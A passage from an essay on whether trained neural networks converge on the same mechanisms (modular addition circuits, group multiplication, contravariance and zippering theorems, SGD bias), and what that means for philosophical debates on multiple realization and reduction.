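Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this algorithm in plain networks and transformers trained on seven groups, with four seeds each. But most groups have several basic representations, and which ones a network learned was somewhat arbitrary. Over 50 seeds on the group of reorderings of five objects, most networks learned two of the six non-trivial representations, usually the same two, but some learned others or more than two. One representation never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general algorithm was universal but the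 particular circuits were not. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out which representations a network learns only after training it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for reorderings of five and six objects in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron took only a few distinct input values, which matched cosets of the group. For instance, one kind of neuron helps determine whether the combined reordering moves object *x* to position *y*. The combined reordering does this only if the first reordering moves *x* to some middle position and the second moves whatever is there to *y*. The neuron receives one of the values −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on where the first reordering puts *x*, plus the negative of the value for the position that the second reordering sends to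 *y*, so the two inputs cancel if the positions match.

ReLU would also give zero for a negative total, so a second neuron with all the signs reversed gives a positive output in those cases. Together, the two neurons compute the total's absolute value, which is zero only if the positions match. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and the ones that hold determine the reordering.

Stander and colleagues used the same architecture and training as Chughtai and colleagues, so they disagree about how to interpret the same kind of network. Their accounts also overlap mathematically. Any function that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is the sum of a constant and a part that belongs to one of the representations Chughtai and colleagues found most often. A coset neuron would therefore pass a test for that representation even if the network never multiplied matrices,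 so a good fit to one formula didn't rule out the other, as with the clock and pizza algorithms.

In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to unify the two accounts, and tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For 45% of the networks they trained on reorderings of five objects, the proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, whereas the earlier explanations yielded no useful guarantee. The test is demanding because a proof can fail even when the explanation is merely incomplete. Still, more than half of the networks could contain something the explanation leaves out.

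McCracken and colleagues think coset neurons support their account, since exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn circuits of this type. So far the evidence comes mainly from modular addition and reorderings, which lie at opposite extremes of complexity. They acknowledge that they didn't test the groups in between.

### What remains of the counterexample

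The "clock" and "pizza" algorithms, originally described as two unrelated ways that networks learn to do modular addition, now look related. Both begin mostly with vector addition, and they differ in how much multiplication attention contributes.

The disc and the torus are a better candidate for multiple realization. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat them as one family because the disc is a projection of the torus, but a projection loses information. On a clock face, (1, 7) and (2, 8) have the same vector sum, so a network that keeps only the sum needs other frequencies to distinguish them. A network with a torus can distinguish them without other frequencies. This affects how each network does the task, so it is arguably a relevant difference between realizers. But the difference results from whether engineers add or concatenate the inputs, so it supports only the modest thesis.

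The seed most clearly affects which frequencies a network uses. Modulo 59 there are 29 frequencies, and so 118,755 possible sets of five. Some of these sets differ only in how we number the inputs and answers. If we multiply every number by 2, sums still come out right, but each frequency changes. If we count sets that differ only by such renumbering as one, 4,095 remain. Two networks with the same training setup but different seeds can therefore differ in a way that no renumbering removes, and a circuit diagram labelled with one network's frequencies would usually be wrong for the other.

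Networks trained from different seeds use different frequencies, which refutes a strong form of universality, on which they would share the same particular circuits. This gives much less support to radical multiple realizability, because every frequency plays the same role. A description that leaves the frequency *f* unspecified fits all of these networks, including how their neurons combine *a* and *b*. The frequencies vary within a single way of doing the job, much as Aizawa's wires vary in length and thickness.

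## Why networks converge and how much that proves

Networks trained on modular addition use different frequencies but mostly combine the numbers in the same way. This may be because few other ways exist, in which case the convergence is evidence about the task itself. It is also possible that many exist and the usual training method finds only some of them, which would make the convergence evidence only about networks trained like these.

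### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

The contravariance principle favours the first explanation. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed it in 2021 to explain why networks that learn to recognize objects come to resemble the visual cortex, even without training on brain recordings. They argued that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, and the more alike those networks should be. Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain background, but far fewer could sort photographs into a thousand categories.

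On one definition, task A is harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. This doesn't guarantee that A's solutions are more alike on average. Suppose five networks solve the easier task, and we can place them on a line at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 according to how they work. The average distance between two of them is 4.4. If only the networks at 0 and 10 also solve the harder task, the average distance rises to 10. We need experiments to find out whether harder tasks make networks more alike.

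Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran such an experiment with 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks. In one task, the network receives signals on several channels and must keep reporting the last nonzero signal on each. The researchers made it harder by adding channels. They then compared the networks' dynamics, meaning how their activations change over time, by fitting a rule that predicts each network's next state from its current one. To compare weights, they used the distance

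*d(W₁, W₂) = min ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖*

where the minimum is over every reordering *P* of the neurons. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons therefore have a distance of 0.

The principle held for the networks' dynamics, which became more alike as the tasks got harder, but not for their weights, which became less alike. The same happened when Huang and colleagues made networks remember a number for longer or report an extra result. They suggest that harder tasks push the weights further from their random starting values, which leaves them more spread out.

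Two of their other results fit the principle less well. A measure of similarity between representations did not follow the same pattern as the dynamics. Larger networks were also more alike at every level, although extra neurons should allow more solutions. A shortage of solutions is therefore probably not the only cause of convergence.

Networks can also differ when their settings are identical. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions to several tasks and likens one level of this variety to multiple realizability. But when the researchers reduced each network's dynamics to a simpler form, only a handful of types remained. That much variety supports the modest thesis but falls well short of supporting the radical one.

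### From similar layers to matching neurons

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems. They distinguish two ways a layer of network A can match a layer of network B. Both concern the neurons' summed inputs, before ReLU or a similar function changes them.

- In weak alignment, one linear map and a constant shift turn A's totals into B's for every input: *z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a*. The map must not lose information.
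- In strong alignment, each neuron in A has its own counterpart in B, with the same total except perhaps for its scale.

Weakly aligned layers need not be strongly aligned, because the map *T* can mix neurons together, as a rotation does. But the first theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the earlier layers must also be strongly aligned, in that every neuron the task uses there has a counterpart in the other network. Roughly, the task uses a neuron if its total is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and the next layer depends on its output.

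The proof for ReLU relies on the bend in a neuron's output where its total crosses zero. Suppose A has two neurons with totals *x₁* and *x₂*, and B has two with totals *x₁ + x₂* and *x₁ − x₂*. These layers are weakly aligned, because we can calculate either pair of totals from the other. But after ReLU, A's outputs bend along the lines *x₁* = 0 and *x₂* = 0, while B's bend along the two diagonals. A linear map can stretch and combine outputs, but it can't move a bend, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned if they use all these neurons. If the next layers are weakly aligned, the neurons before them must bend in the same places, so A's neurons match B's one to one.

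The number of guaranteed matches depends on the task. Let *d* be the number of neurons in the layer, and let *m* be the smallest number that any network of the same general design must use there to get its error down to a given level. If network A achieves that level, then

*share of A's neurons with a counterpart ≥ m / d*

If the task requires 40 of 64 neurons, at least 62.5% have counterparts, but the guaranteed share falls to 6.25% if the task requires only 4. This makes the contravariance principle precise, with *m* measuring how hard the task is.

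### Zippering

The first theorem assumes that two successive layers are weakly aligned. Another theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer compared. Under certain conditions, the layer before it must then be strongly aligned, and so must every earlier layer. Networks that compute the same function would then have the same neurons at every layer, which would be a serious problem for the many-realizers position.

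Yamins and Nayebi took the name "zippering" from an experiment in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several copies of a network based on AlexNet, changing only the seeds for the starting weights and the order of the data. The neurons used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The researchers then tried to predict each neuron's activation in one network from a weighted sum of activations in the same layer of another.

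The predictions were accurate for the totals before softplus but only moderately accurate for the outputs after it, especially in the middle layers. They were accurate again for the next layer's totals. The networks thus became less similar after each softplus and more similar again before the next. When Thobani and colleagues reversed the softplus, applied a linear map and then reapplied the softplus, they predicted the outputs much better. A seven-layer network trained on a million examples did little better, so the simpler method probably captured most of what was predictable.

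These results support weak alignment but count against strong alignment. If every neuron had an exact counterpart, the outputs after softplus would match as closely as the totals before it. Yamins and Nayebi think that softplus acts partly on directions specific to each seed, and that the next layer's weights then remove them. If so, the neurons involved don't have exact counterparts. Thobani and colleagues also found that pairing individual neurons gave the worst predictions of all the methods they tried, so their networks have more in common as whole layers than as collections of neurons.

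The exact theorem also requires exact alignment at the last layer, which real networks never have. Yamins and Nayebi therefore proved an approximate version. If *e* is the mismatch at the last layer and *L* is the most that a mismatch can grow with each step back, then after *k* steps

*share of neurons matched to accuracy θ ≥ 1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d)*

This simplified form assumes the same *L* at every layer. Suppose *d* = 64, *θ* = 0.9, *e* = 0.01 and *L* = 3. The theorem then guarantees matches for about 99.9% of the neurons one step back, but four steps back the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated *L* for real architectures, so nobody knows how far back the guarantee extends in them.

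### Whether real networks meet the conditions

The zippering theorems apply only to minimal networks, whose layers contain no redundant neurons, such as duplicates. They also require generic parameters, which rules out certain coincidences among the weights that would have probability zero if the weights were drawn at random. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that trained weights are not drawn at random, but they see no reason why training should favour the exceptions.

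For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi derive a form of strong alignment in the attention heads and the blocks of ordinary neurons, but only weak alignment in the residual stream. The alignment there is weak because no rule acts on each coordinate separately, so nothing singles out particular directions. This fits McCann's finding that separately trained transformers differ by rotations that look random.

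The theorems' prediction for the blocks of neurons fits the evidence less well. Gurnee and colleagues examined those neurons in five copies of GPT-2 and classed only about 1.3% as universal. This doesn't refute the theorems, since the five copies don't compute exactly the same function and may not be minimal. But we can't assume that the theorems' guarantees hold for language models of this kind.

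Yamins and Nayebi argue that large networks may be closer to minimal than they look. A network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the neurons in each layer. A common vision transformer has 3,072 neurons in each block, which is modest given the variety of photographs it must handle. Language models also keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the extra neurons are useful.

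However, a larger network may perform better and still use many more neurons than that performance requires. GPT-2 small has backup heads that contribute little until researchers disable other heads, which looks like redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi propose measuring *m* by removing neurons or retraining narrower networks. Without such measurements, the guarantee for a given layer could be closer to 6% than to 60%.

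### Solutions that training doesn't find

The training method can cause convergence even when a task has many solutions. Consider again the neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights can be any positive numbers with a product of 6. The task doesn't favour any pair. But the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), does. It adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and its effect is roughly to minimize

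*average error + η × average squared gradient*

where *η* depends on the size of the adjustments, and the gradient measures how sharply the error changes with the weights. If the data contain some random noise, the second term for this neuron is proportional to *w₁² + w₂²*. That sum is 37 for weights of 1 and 6, 13 for weights of 2 and 3, and 12 for two weights of √6, or about 2.45. SGD therefore tends towards equal weights.

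*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves a similar result for whole networks without ReLU. Almost all of the best solutions for such networks are unaligned, because one layer can apply any reversible linear transformation and the next can undo it. Yet under this approximation to SGD, two networks always end up with the same representation, apart from rotation and scale, even if they have different depths and widths and receive different linear transformations of the data.

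The proof assumes that the error left after training doesn't depend on the input. Shi and colleagues' linear networks compressed data and so lost more of some inputs than of others, which may be why they didn't align under ordinary training. The proof also gives a reason to doubt that trained networks have generic parameters, because in the setting it covers, SGD reliably reaches solutions that a random choice among the best ones would almost never select.

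These solutions differ only by linear changes that cancel out, so they are poor examples of different mechanisms. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) found better examples in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. In one of their tasks, a recurrent network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must keep a running total of whichever signal the cue selects. They trained networks with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All of the networks learned the same solution, which stores the total as a position along a line of nearly stable states, with a separate line for each cue. The activity stays in place until new input moves it.

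Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with a penalty for resembling the first:

*loss = error + λS*

Here *S* measures how well a linear map can predict the first network's activity from the new network's, excluding the part that directly produces the output, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The new network stored the total in oscillating activity instead of as a position along a line. They also trained a third network with a penalty for resembling either of the first two. Across three tasks, the alternative solutions sometimes did better than the standard ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

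The bead-like and oscillating solutions are good candidates for multiple realization within one architecture. Someone who examined only the standard networks would have found the same solution every time and might have concluded that no other existed. Ordinary training seems to favour simple solutions, and this bias, rather than the task, produced the agreement. But the tasks were fairly simple, so Cao and Yamins could reply that harder tasks would leave fewer alternatives.

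### Five matches or one

Biologists distinguish similarities inherited from a common ancestor from those that evolved independently. Bats and birds inherited the same main arm bones, but their wings evolved separately. The wings are therefore better evidence of what flight requires than the bones, which are weak evidence. The separately evolved eyes that Putnam discussed are similarly useful evidence of what vision requires.

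Some networks are alike because of something close to common descent. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models all started from the same trained copy of BERT. Networks trained from scratch with different seeds are more independent, but they are still built and trained in the same way, and the comparisons of untrained networks showed that architecture alone can produce some agreement.

Bayes' rule shows how much these shared causes matter. Compare two views of a task. On the constrained view, few mechanisms can perform it. On the radical view, the possible mechanisms vary almost without limit. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds between them as follows:

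*new odds = old odds × (probability on the constrained view / probability on the radical view)*

Suppose, for illustration, that a match between two networks has a probability of 0.8 on the constrained view and 0.2 on the radical view. One match multiplies the odds in favour of the constrained view by 4, and five independent matches multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024. But suppose one shared cause, such as a bias in SGD, guarantees that all five comparisons come out the same way. After the first match, the other four are certain on either view and don't change the odds, so all five together multiply them by only 4.

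Someone who started at 10 to 1 against the constrained view would end up at about 102 to 1 in favour in the first case, but still at 2.5 to 1 against in the second. Real comparisons probably fall between the two. For example, if each later match had a probability of 0.95 on the constrained view and 0.8 on the radical view, the five matches together would multiply the odds by about 8.

This calculation is about which mechanisms a task allows. If the question is instead whether networks from that recipe differ widely, the shared recipe is not a problem. Each new seed then gives another independent sample, so five separate pairs of networks can count as five pieces of evidence. The same experiment can therefore strongly support the claim that similar networks work alike while giving weak evidence that no other mechanism could perform the task.

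Researchers can test which shared causes matter by changing one at a time. Wang and colleagues replaced a transformer with Mamba, and the average correlation between features fell only slightly, so attention can't be the main reason for the features the two models share. Bali and colleagues changed the training procedure, and attention heads became more alike, so at least some of the similarity between heads depends on how the models are trained.

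### Human-scale data

Some critics of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis think shared data explains most of the convergence. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras built to record the light people can see. Language models learn from what people wrote about many of the same things. If both develop similar representations of cars, they may have converged on how people photograph and describe cars rather than on the structure of the world itself.

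Adding more datasets wouldn't fully answer this objection, because even in medicine or astronomy people choose what to measure and build the instruments. A network trained only on simulations of quantum systems might develop features with no counterpart in current models. Ziyin and Chuang cite a finding that models trained on completely unrelated data don't align at all.

This is a serious objection to the idea that networks are discovering reality's own structure, but it does little to support the radical thesis, because it accepts that networks converge and offers an explanation. Yamins and Nayebi point out that the contravariance principle is about solutions to the same task, while the Platonic hypothesis is about different tasks that concern the same world. If the task is to classify a particular set of photographs, the photographs are part of the task, whoever chose them. The radical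 thesis implies that networks should still classify them by many different mechanisms.

Networks also converge when trained on modular addition, where the data are sums and no photographer or writer has selected what to include. In vision, early layers of AlexNet learn to detect edges at particular angles, much as neurons in V1 do, even though animals don't learn to see from photographs. But animals live among objects of roughly the same size as those in the photographs, so this example doesn't answer the part of the objection about scale.

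### Adding without circles

An ordinary computer processor can add modulo *n* without using circles or frequencies. To add 40 and 30 modulo 59, it adds the binary numbers 101000 and 011110 digit by digit, with carrying, and gets 1000110, which is 70. Since 70 is at least 59, it subtracts 59 and gets 11. So modular addition has at least two relevantly different realizers, and would even if every trained network used waves. Convergence among trained networks therefore can't show that a function has only one possible realizer.

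A processor is a different kind of system, but a neural network could use the same method. If *a* and *b* are binary digits, then

- *ReLU(a + b − 1)* is 1 only when both are 1, which gives the digit to carry;
- *ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)* is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, which gives the digit to write down.

An engineer could combine such neurons by hand, setting the weights of a deep enough network so that it adds the way a processor does. So finding the same mechanism in every training run wouldn't show that other mechanisms are impossible, even for networks of one architecture.

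One version of the radical thesis holds that networks with the same architecture, training method and data do in fact differ widely in mechanism. Repeated matches across seeds are direct evidence against this version, at least for the tasks and training methods that researchers have sampled. They are not evidence against the claim that a function could have realizers that vary without limit, or against wide variation in individual weights, which Huang and colleagues found even where the dynamics were alike.

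Horgan's suspicion about people is harder to test. Thobani and colleagues question whether differences between seeds resemble differences between brains. They also compared the neural responses of 31 mice to 118 visual stimuli. As with the networks, they predicted one mouse's responses from those of the others better when they accounted for the neurons' nonlinearity. This is some evidence that brains of one species have similar representations, but it doesn't show whether the mice compute them in the same way.

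## What convergence implies for reduction and autonomy

Suppose all networks of one kind add by the same mechanism. Whether adding, for them, is just that mechanism depends on what a reduction has to achieve. Philosophers on both sides of the debate have mistakenly concluded that if each network adds in its own way, nobody who studies addition needs to look inside them.

### Nagel's model

The best-known account of reduction comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who set it out most fully in 1961. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* entry explains, Nagel thought that one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's laws. If the theories use different vocabularies, the derivation also needs the bridge laws described earlier, which match terms of one with terms of the other. Nagel added the less formal conditions that the bridge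 laws should be well supported by evidence and that the lower-level theory should help correct or extend the higher-level one.

Grokking, in which networks memorize a sample of sums long before they can answer the rest, is an example of a higher-level law about networks. To reduce this law on Nagel's model, a researcher would need one bridge law that matches "has memorized the sample" with a pattern of weights, and another that matches "can add" with a second pattern. They would also need a lower-level law by which training changes the first pattern into the second.

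Fodor thought multiple realization blocked the derivation of higher-level laws from lower-level ones, because the lower-level side of a bridge law would be a list of realizers and not a kind. For "can add", the list would contain every set of weights that implements addition, and there are infinitely many. He also thought that requiring every science to reduce to physics had the odd consequence that the more a special science succeeds, the more it ought to disappear.

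### Weaker links and narrower domains

In 1979 Robert Richardson replied that Nagel's derivations need only a one-way link, *P₁x → S₁x*, rather than a two-way bridge law. Under such a link, a certain set of weights is sufficient for adding but not necessary, so the derivation still works if there are other realizers.

However, we can derive less from one-way links. If we know that certain weights are sufficient for adding modulo 59, we can derive what a network with those weights will do, but not a law about all networks that add modulo 59, because some of them may have other weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on multiple realizability notes that Richardson's reply also seems to leave the argument against type identity unanswered.

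David Lewis had taken another approach in 1969. He thought claims about pain are relative to a type of nervous system, just as claims about a winning lottery number are relative to a week. The statements "there is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" look inconsistent until we add that there is one winning number per week, that 03 won this week and that 61 won last week.

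Kim developed this into a theory of local reduction. He put a condition in front of each bridge law:

*If x is a system of kind K, then x is in mental state M ↔ x is in physical state P*

Each kind of system has its own law, with the same *M* but a different *P*. Kim thought that reductions in science usually have this form. Temperature is a common example. In a gas, it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the molecules of a solid can only vibrate in place, so physicists identify its temperature with a different average. Temperature is different again in a plasma, where the molecules have broken apart, and even a vacuum can have a temperature.

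Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, thought local reductions were genuine but doubted that they settled the debate over reductionism. If human pain reduces to a neural state but pain in general doesn't, a psychology that uses pain in general to explain things would still not reduce.

### Temperature in a single gas

Local reduction also seems to fail if realizers vary within one system. Endicott argued that the reductionist would have to narrow the reduction from humans to an individual, Sally, and then to Sally at a single moment. John Bickle, following suggestions by Clifford Hooker and Berent Enç, replied in 1998 that science already contains a successful reduction of this sort.

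The temperature of a gas in a container depends on the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and indefinitely many arrangements of molecules have the same average. For example, four molecules with energies of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have the same average energy as four molecules with energies of 3 each. The arrangement changes constantly as molecules collide, even when the temperature stays the same. Temperature therefore has different realizers in one system from moment to moment, as Horgan suspected of beliefs, yet physicists regard temperature as a textbook case of reduction.

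The reduction works because all these arrangements share a mechanical property, an average that a physicist can calculate from the masses and speeds of the molecules without mentioning temperature. Fodor's example of money is different because shells, banknotes and signatures share no physical quantity. The number of realizers therefore matters less than whether the lower-level science has a single description that fits them all.

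The weights of the single neuron discussed earlier are like the gas in this respect. Infinitely many pairs of weights compute the same function, but all of them meet a single condition, that their product is 6.

Fodor might answer that Bickle and Hooker have changed the meaning of reduction. In a 1974 footnote, he wrote that he suspected looser versions of reductionism had the same basic defect as the classical one, but that he wouldn't try to prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this answer would limit the argument from multiple realizability. Many philosophers have used that argument against every form of reduction, and if it refutes only the strictest form, their conclusion is much weaker than it looked.

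### Depth and breadth

Sober questioned whether a list of realizers is a problem at all. Suppose *P* has the realizers *A₁* to *Aₙ*, *Q* has the realizers *B₁* to *Bₙ*, and a lower-level law connects each *Aᵢ* to *Bᵢ*. Then we can derive "if *P* then *Q*" as follows:

1. If *Aᵢ* then *Bᵢ*, for each *i*.
2. So if *A₁* or … or *Aₙ*, then *B₁* or … or *Bₙ*.
3. *P* if and only if *A₁* or … or *Aₙ*.
4. *Q* if and only if *B₁* or … or *Bₙ*.
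5. So if *P* then *Q*.

Fodor would deny that steps 2 to 4 are laws, because they contain lists of alternatives joined by "or". Sober answered that the derivation still seems to explain why the higher-level law holds. He also doubted that such lists disqualify a statement from being a law. For example, the law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C covers 101°C, 102°C and so on. He granted that water boils by the same process at each of these temperatures, whereas the realizers of *P* may work in quite different ways, but he didn't see why this difference would keep a list of them out of a law.

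Sober then turned to Putnam's argument about explanation. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, fits through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam held that the sizes and shapes explain this, and that a description of every particle in the peg would not, or would be a terrible explanation. Sober thought Putnam had confused explaining too much with not explaining at all. The peg's particles, unlike its colour, are relevant to whether it fits, even if few people want that much detail.

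"Science aims for depth as well as breadth", Sober wrote. A higher-level explanation covers more cases, a lower-level one gives more detail about each, and no objective rule makes one better than the other. His main illustration is smoking. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, *A₁* or *A₂*. Then the probability that a smoker gets cancer is an average:

*p = p₁ · Pr(A₁ | smoker) + p₂ · Pr(A₂ | smoker)*

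If one carcinogen is more dangerous than the other, someone who knows which one a smoker inhaled can give a better estimate than *p*.

The same formula applies to the copies of BERT that learned different strategies for judging sentence pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that half the copies rely on syntax and get 60% of the swapped sentences right, while the other half rely on shared words and get 4% right. Someone who knows only how the models were trained can predict an accuracy of 32%, which is wrong for every copy. The lower-level description improves the prediction here because the realizers differ. If all the copies used the same strategy, knowing it would help explain their accuracy but wouldn't improve the prediction.

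Sober also argued that opponents of reduction usually accept more than they realize. They assume that a system's lower-level properties fix its higher-level ones. It follows that once we know all the physical facts at one time, the higher-level facts at that time can't improve our predictions:

*Pr(later event | physical facts and higher-level facts) = Pr(later event | physical facts)*

In an ordinary trained network, the weights and the input determine the output scores, so learning that the network uses a clock or a pizza algorithm adds nothing to a prediction already calculated from the weights. Sober called this "reductionism of a sort", and it holds whether or not different networks converge on the same algorithm.

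### Reducing modular addition

Kim's formula fits the networks that learn modular addition:

*If x is a network of kind K, then x adds modulo n ↔ x runs algorithm A*

Here *A* is the shared method of combining waves of a few frequencies. *K* must specify the network's training as well as its architecture, because an engineer could set the weights of a similar network by hand to add by carrying digits. *K* must also exclude networks that have memorized every sum. With *K* defined this way, the evidence for a shared algorithm is also evidence that the capacity reduces locally to that algorithm.

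This is a modest success for reduction, because an algorithm is defined by what its steps do, so other kinds of system could also run it. McGrath and Russin make a similar point about Bechtel and Mundale's defence of type identity. If we define the prefrontal cortex by its role in planning and control, we can identify planning and control with activity in the prefrontal cortex. But then a silicon chip could count as a prefrontal cortex too. McGrath and Russin call such a victory "pyrrhic", because the brain state has become the kind of abstract, multiply realizable state that Putnam and Fodor had in mind.

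Fodor's argument can then be applied to the algorithm itself. Algorithm *A* has many realizers, since networks trained from different seeds use different frequencies, and even networks with the same frequencies have different weights. Running *A* is therefore not identical to having any particular set of weights. So although the capacity loses its autonomy when it reduces to the algorithm, the algorithm is still autonomous from the weights.

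How much autonomy the algorithm has depends on whether its realizers are more like the gas or more like money. The formula for a simple neuron, a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, leaves the frequency and phases open, so it covers neurons in hundreds of networks. It partly unifies these networks, as average kinetic energy unifies the different molecular states of a gas at one temperature. The formula is less exact, because it doesn't fit every neuron in networks with learned attention. It also describes activations, and nobody has stated an equally simple condition on the weights of every architecture. Still, these networks look more like the gas, and a reductionist of Bickle's kind could accept all their variety.

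If networks didn't converge, local reduction would have to proceed one network at a time. This would be less hopeless than Endicott's reduction of Sally's pain at 2 a.m., because a trained network's weights can stay fixed indefinitely and engineers can copy them exactly. An account of one set of weights would cover every copy of that network on every machine. The resulting science would still be narrow, closer to the one Olah and colleagues feared.

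### Two kinds of autonomy

Some philosophers have drawn the stronger conclusion that if the mind could run on many kinds of hardware, psychologists can ignore the brain, much as a programmer can usually ignore the computer's wiring. McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realization supports ontological autonomy, given plausible premises such as Fodor's claim about lists, but deny that it entails methodological autonomy.

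They return to chess to show why. Someone who studies strategy can ignore what the pawns are made of, because controlling the centre of the board is good play with plastic pieces or with icons on a screen. But this person already knows the rules. An observer who has to work out the rules by watching people play can learn from the pieces themselves. On an ordinary board, the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a strong clue that they move in the same way. Pawns are multiply realized, and a set made of coconuts may offer no such clue, but that doesn't make the ordinary set less informative.

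Researchers who study minds or trained networks are in the observer's position. Nobody gives them the rules, so they have to use whatever clues they can find in the realizer. They need to be able to interpret that particular realizer, regardless of how many others exist.

McGrath and Russin trace the mistake to two opposing camps. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could at best be "mere" implementations of the symbolic processes psychologists already study, and that psychologists could therefore learn little from them. McGrath and Russin reply that an implementation can be informative. If a language model turns out to use syntactic structure, linguists can examine which operations it uses and whether these had to be built in, and may revise their theories as a result.

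On McGrath and Russin's reading, Bechtel and Mundale made the same assumption but argued in the opposite direction, concluding that multiple realization is false because neuroscience is plainly relevant to psychology. Their argument therefore fails too, much as Aizawa and Gillett had objected. McGrath and Russin acknowledge that psychologists might have some other reason to work from the top down, and that rejecting this assumption doesn't settle whether minds are multiply realized.

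Studying circuits can therefore be worthwhile even if universality fails. Nanda and colleagues described how one transformer adds modulo 113. Even if no other network worked that way, they would have discovered that a network can add using waves, which few people would have guessed from its answers. They would also have given other researchers a hypothesis to test and methods for testing it. If universality failed, such findings would generalize less widely, so researchers would learn less from the same amount of work. That would be a serious practical loss, but the findings would still be relevant to the higher level.

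Convergence doesn't threaten functionalism either. Functionalism defines mental states by their causes and effects, and this definition doesn't require that they be physically realized in many ways. In a note to *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao considers the objection that functionalism without multiple realizability doesn't deserve the name, because it no longer guarantees the autonomy of psychology. She replies that autonomy depends on an empirical claim, so a theory that assumes it in advance is "exhibiting a failing and not a virtue". A functionalist and a type identity theorist could agree about which systems have minds and disagree only about why. Likewise, someone can define modular addition by its inputs and outputs and still accept that every trained network computes it the same way.

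Higher-level sciences may not need multiple realization to justify them. Polger and Shapiro think it is too rare to do so, and they propose in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* that a science is justified by giving causal explanations, which identify what makes a difference to what. By this standard, a description of a network's algorithm is legitimate if it passes a test like Geiger and colleagues' interventions, even if no other network runs that algorithm.

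### Why details stop mattering

If particles make up everything, Fodor's picture doesn't explain why systems with very different particles obey the same higher-level laws. Loewer's *Why is there Anything Except Physics* (2019) quotes Fodor's 1997 admission that he didn't even know how to think about why there is anything except physics.

In 2000 Robert Batterman proposed that physicists already had an answer for some systems. What they call universality, he argued, is multiple realization, and they can explain it. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, gives the example of fluids near their critical points. In a sealed container, liquid water and its vapour have different densities, but the difference shrinks as the temperature rises and vanishes at 647 kelvin. For carbon dioxide, this happens at about 304 kelvin. Just below the critical temperature, both follow the same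 rule:

*density difference ∝ εᵝ*

Here *ε* is the relative distance from the critical temperature, and *β* is about 0.35. Halving that distance cuts the density difference by about 22%, whatever the fluid. As a block of iron warms, its magnetization falls in the same way, with the same *β* to within experimental error. In a model of a flat magnetic film, however, *β* is 1/8.

Physicists explain this with a procedure called the renormalization group. In a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, they divide the grid into blocks of nine, replace each block with a single magnet pointing the way most of the nine do, shrink the new grid to the old spacing, and repeat. Each round discards some detail. At the critical point, the descriptions of many different materials end up at the same fixed point, a description that further rounds leave unchanged. The analysis also shows that *β* depends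 only on the system's symmetry and number of dimensions, not on the details that distinguish iron from carbon dioxide.

Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger object that the explanation is more ordinary. They argue that different systems behave alike because they share certain features, and that citing those features is enough. Batterman replies that this leaves out the main question of why those features matter and the others don't.

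Batterman has also argued that such explanations can't be reduced, partly because the mathematics requires an infinitely large system. Franklin (2019) disagrees in *Universality Reduced*. The procedure assumes that a system near its critical point looks similar at every scale, and Franklin explains this similarity from the behaviour of molecules. At the critical point, turning liquid into vapour takes no extra energy and the fluid is extremely easy to compress, so bubbles can grow to any size. In some fluids, these bubbles scatter enough light to turn the clear liquid milky white. Real systems look similar only over a limited range of scales, so Franklin treats the infinite system as a convenient approximation. He calls his argument heuristic, but it makes the procedure's success much less mysterious.

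Franklin would still keep the higher-level explanation, because it is simpler and applies more widely. He also says that any explanation of a shared pattern must show that the systems have certain features in common and that their other differences are irrelevant. The differences may become irrelevant for different reasons in different systems. In *Can Multiple Realisation be Explained?*, also from 2019, he applies this approach to electrical conductors and concludes, against Polger and Shapiro, that multiple realization is commonplace.

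### Whether the same could hold for networks

An explanation of why networks converge would need the same two parts. It would identify the task, the architecture and the training method as the common features, and rule out the starting weights and the order of the data as irrelevant details. Ziyin and Chuang's proof comes closest, though it covers only networks without ReLU. Training loosely resembles the physicists' renormalization procedure, because networks with different starting points reach the same end point, but it changes the network itself, whereas renormalization changes only the description of a material.

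The explanation for modular addition is incomplete. McCracken and colleagues' estimate of how many frequencies a network needs doesn't depend on which ones it learns. They also found that the learned embedding matters, but they don't explain why. Batterman finds the same gap in Lange's and Reutlinger's accounts.

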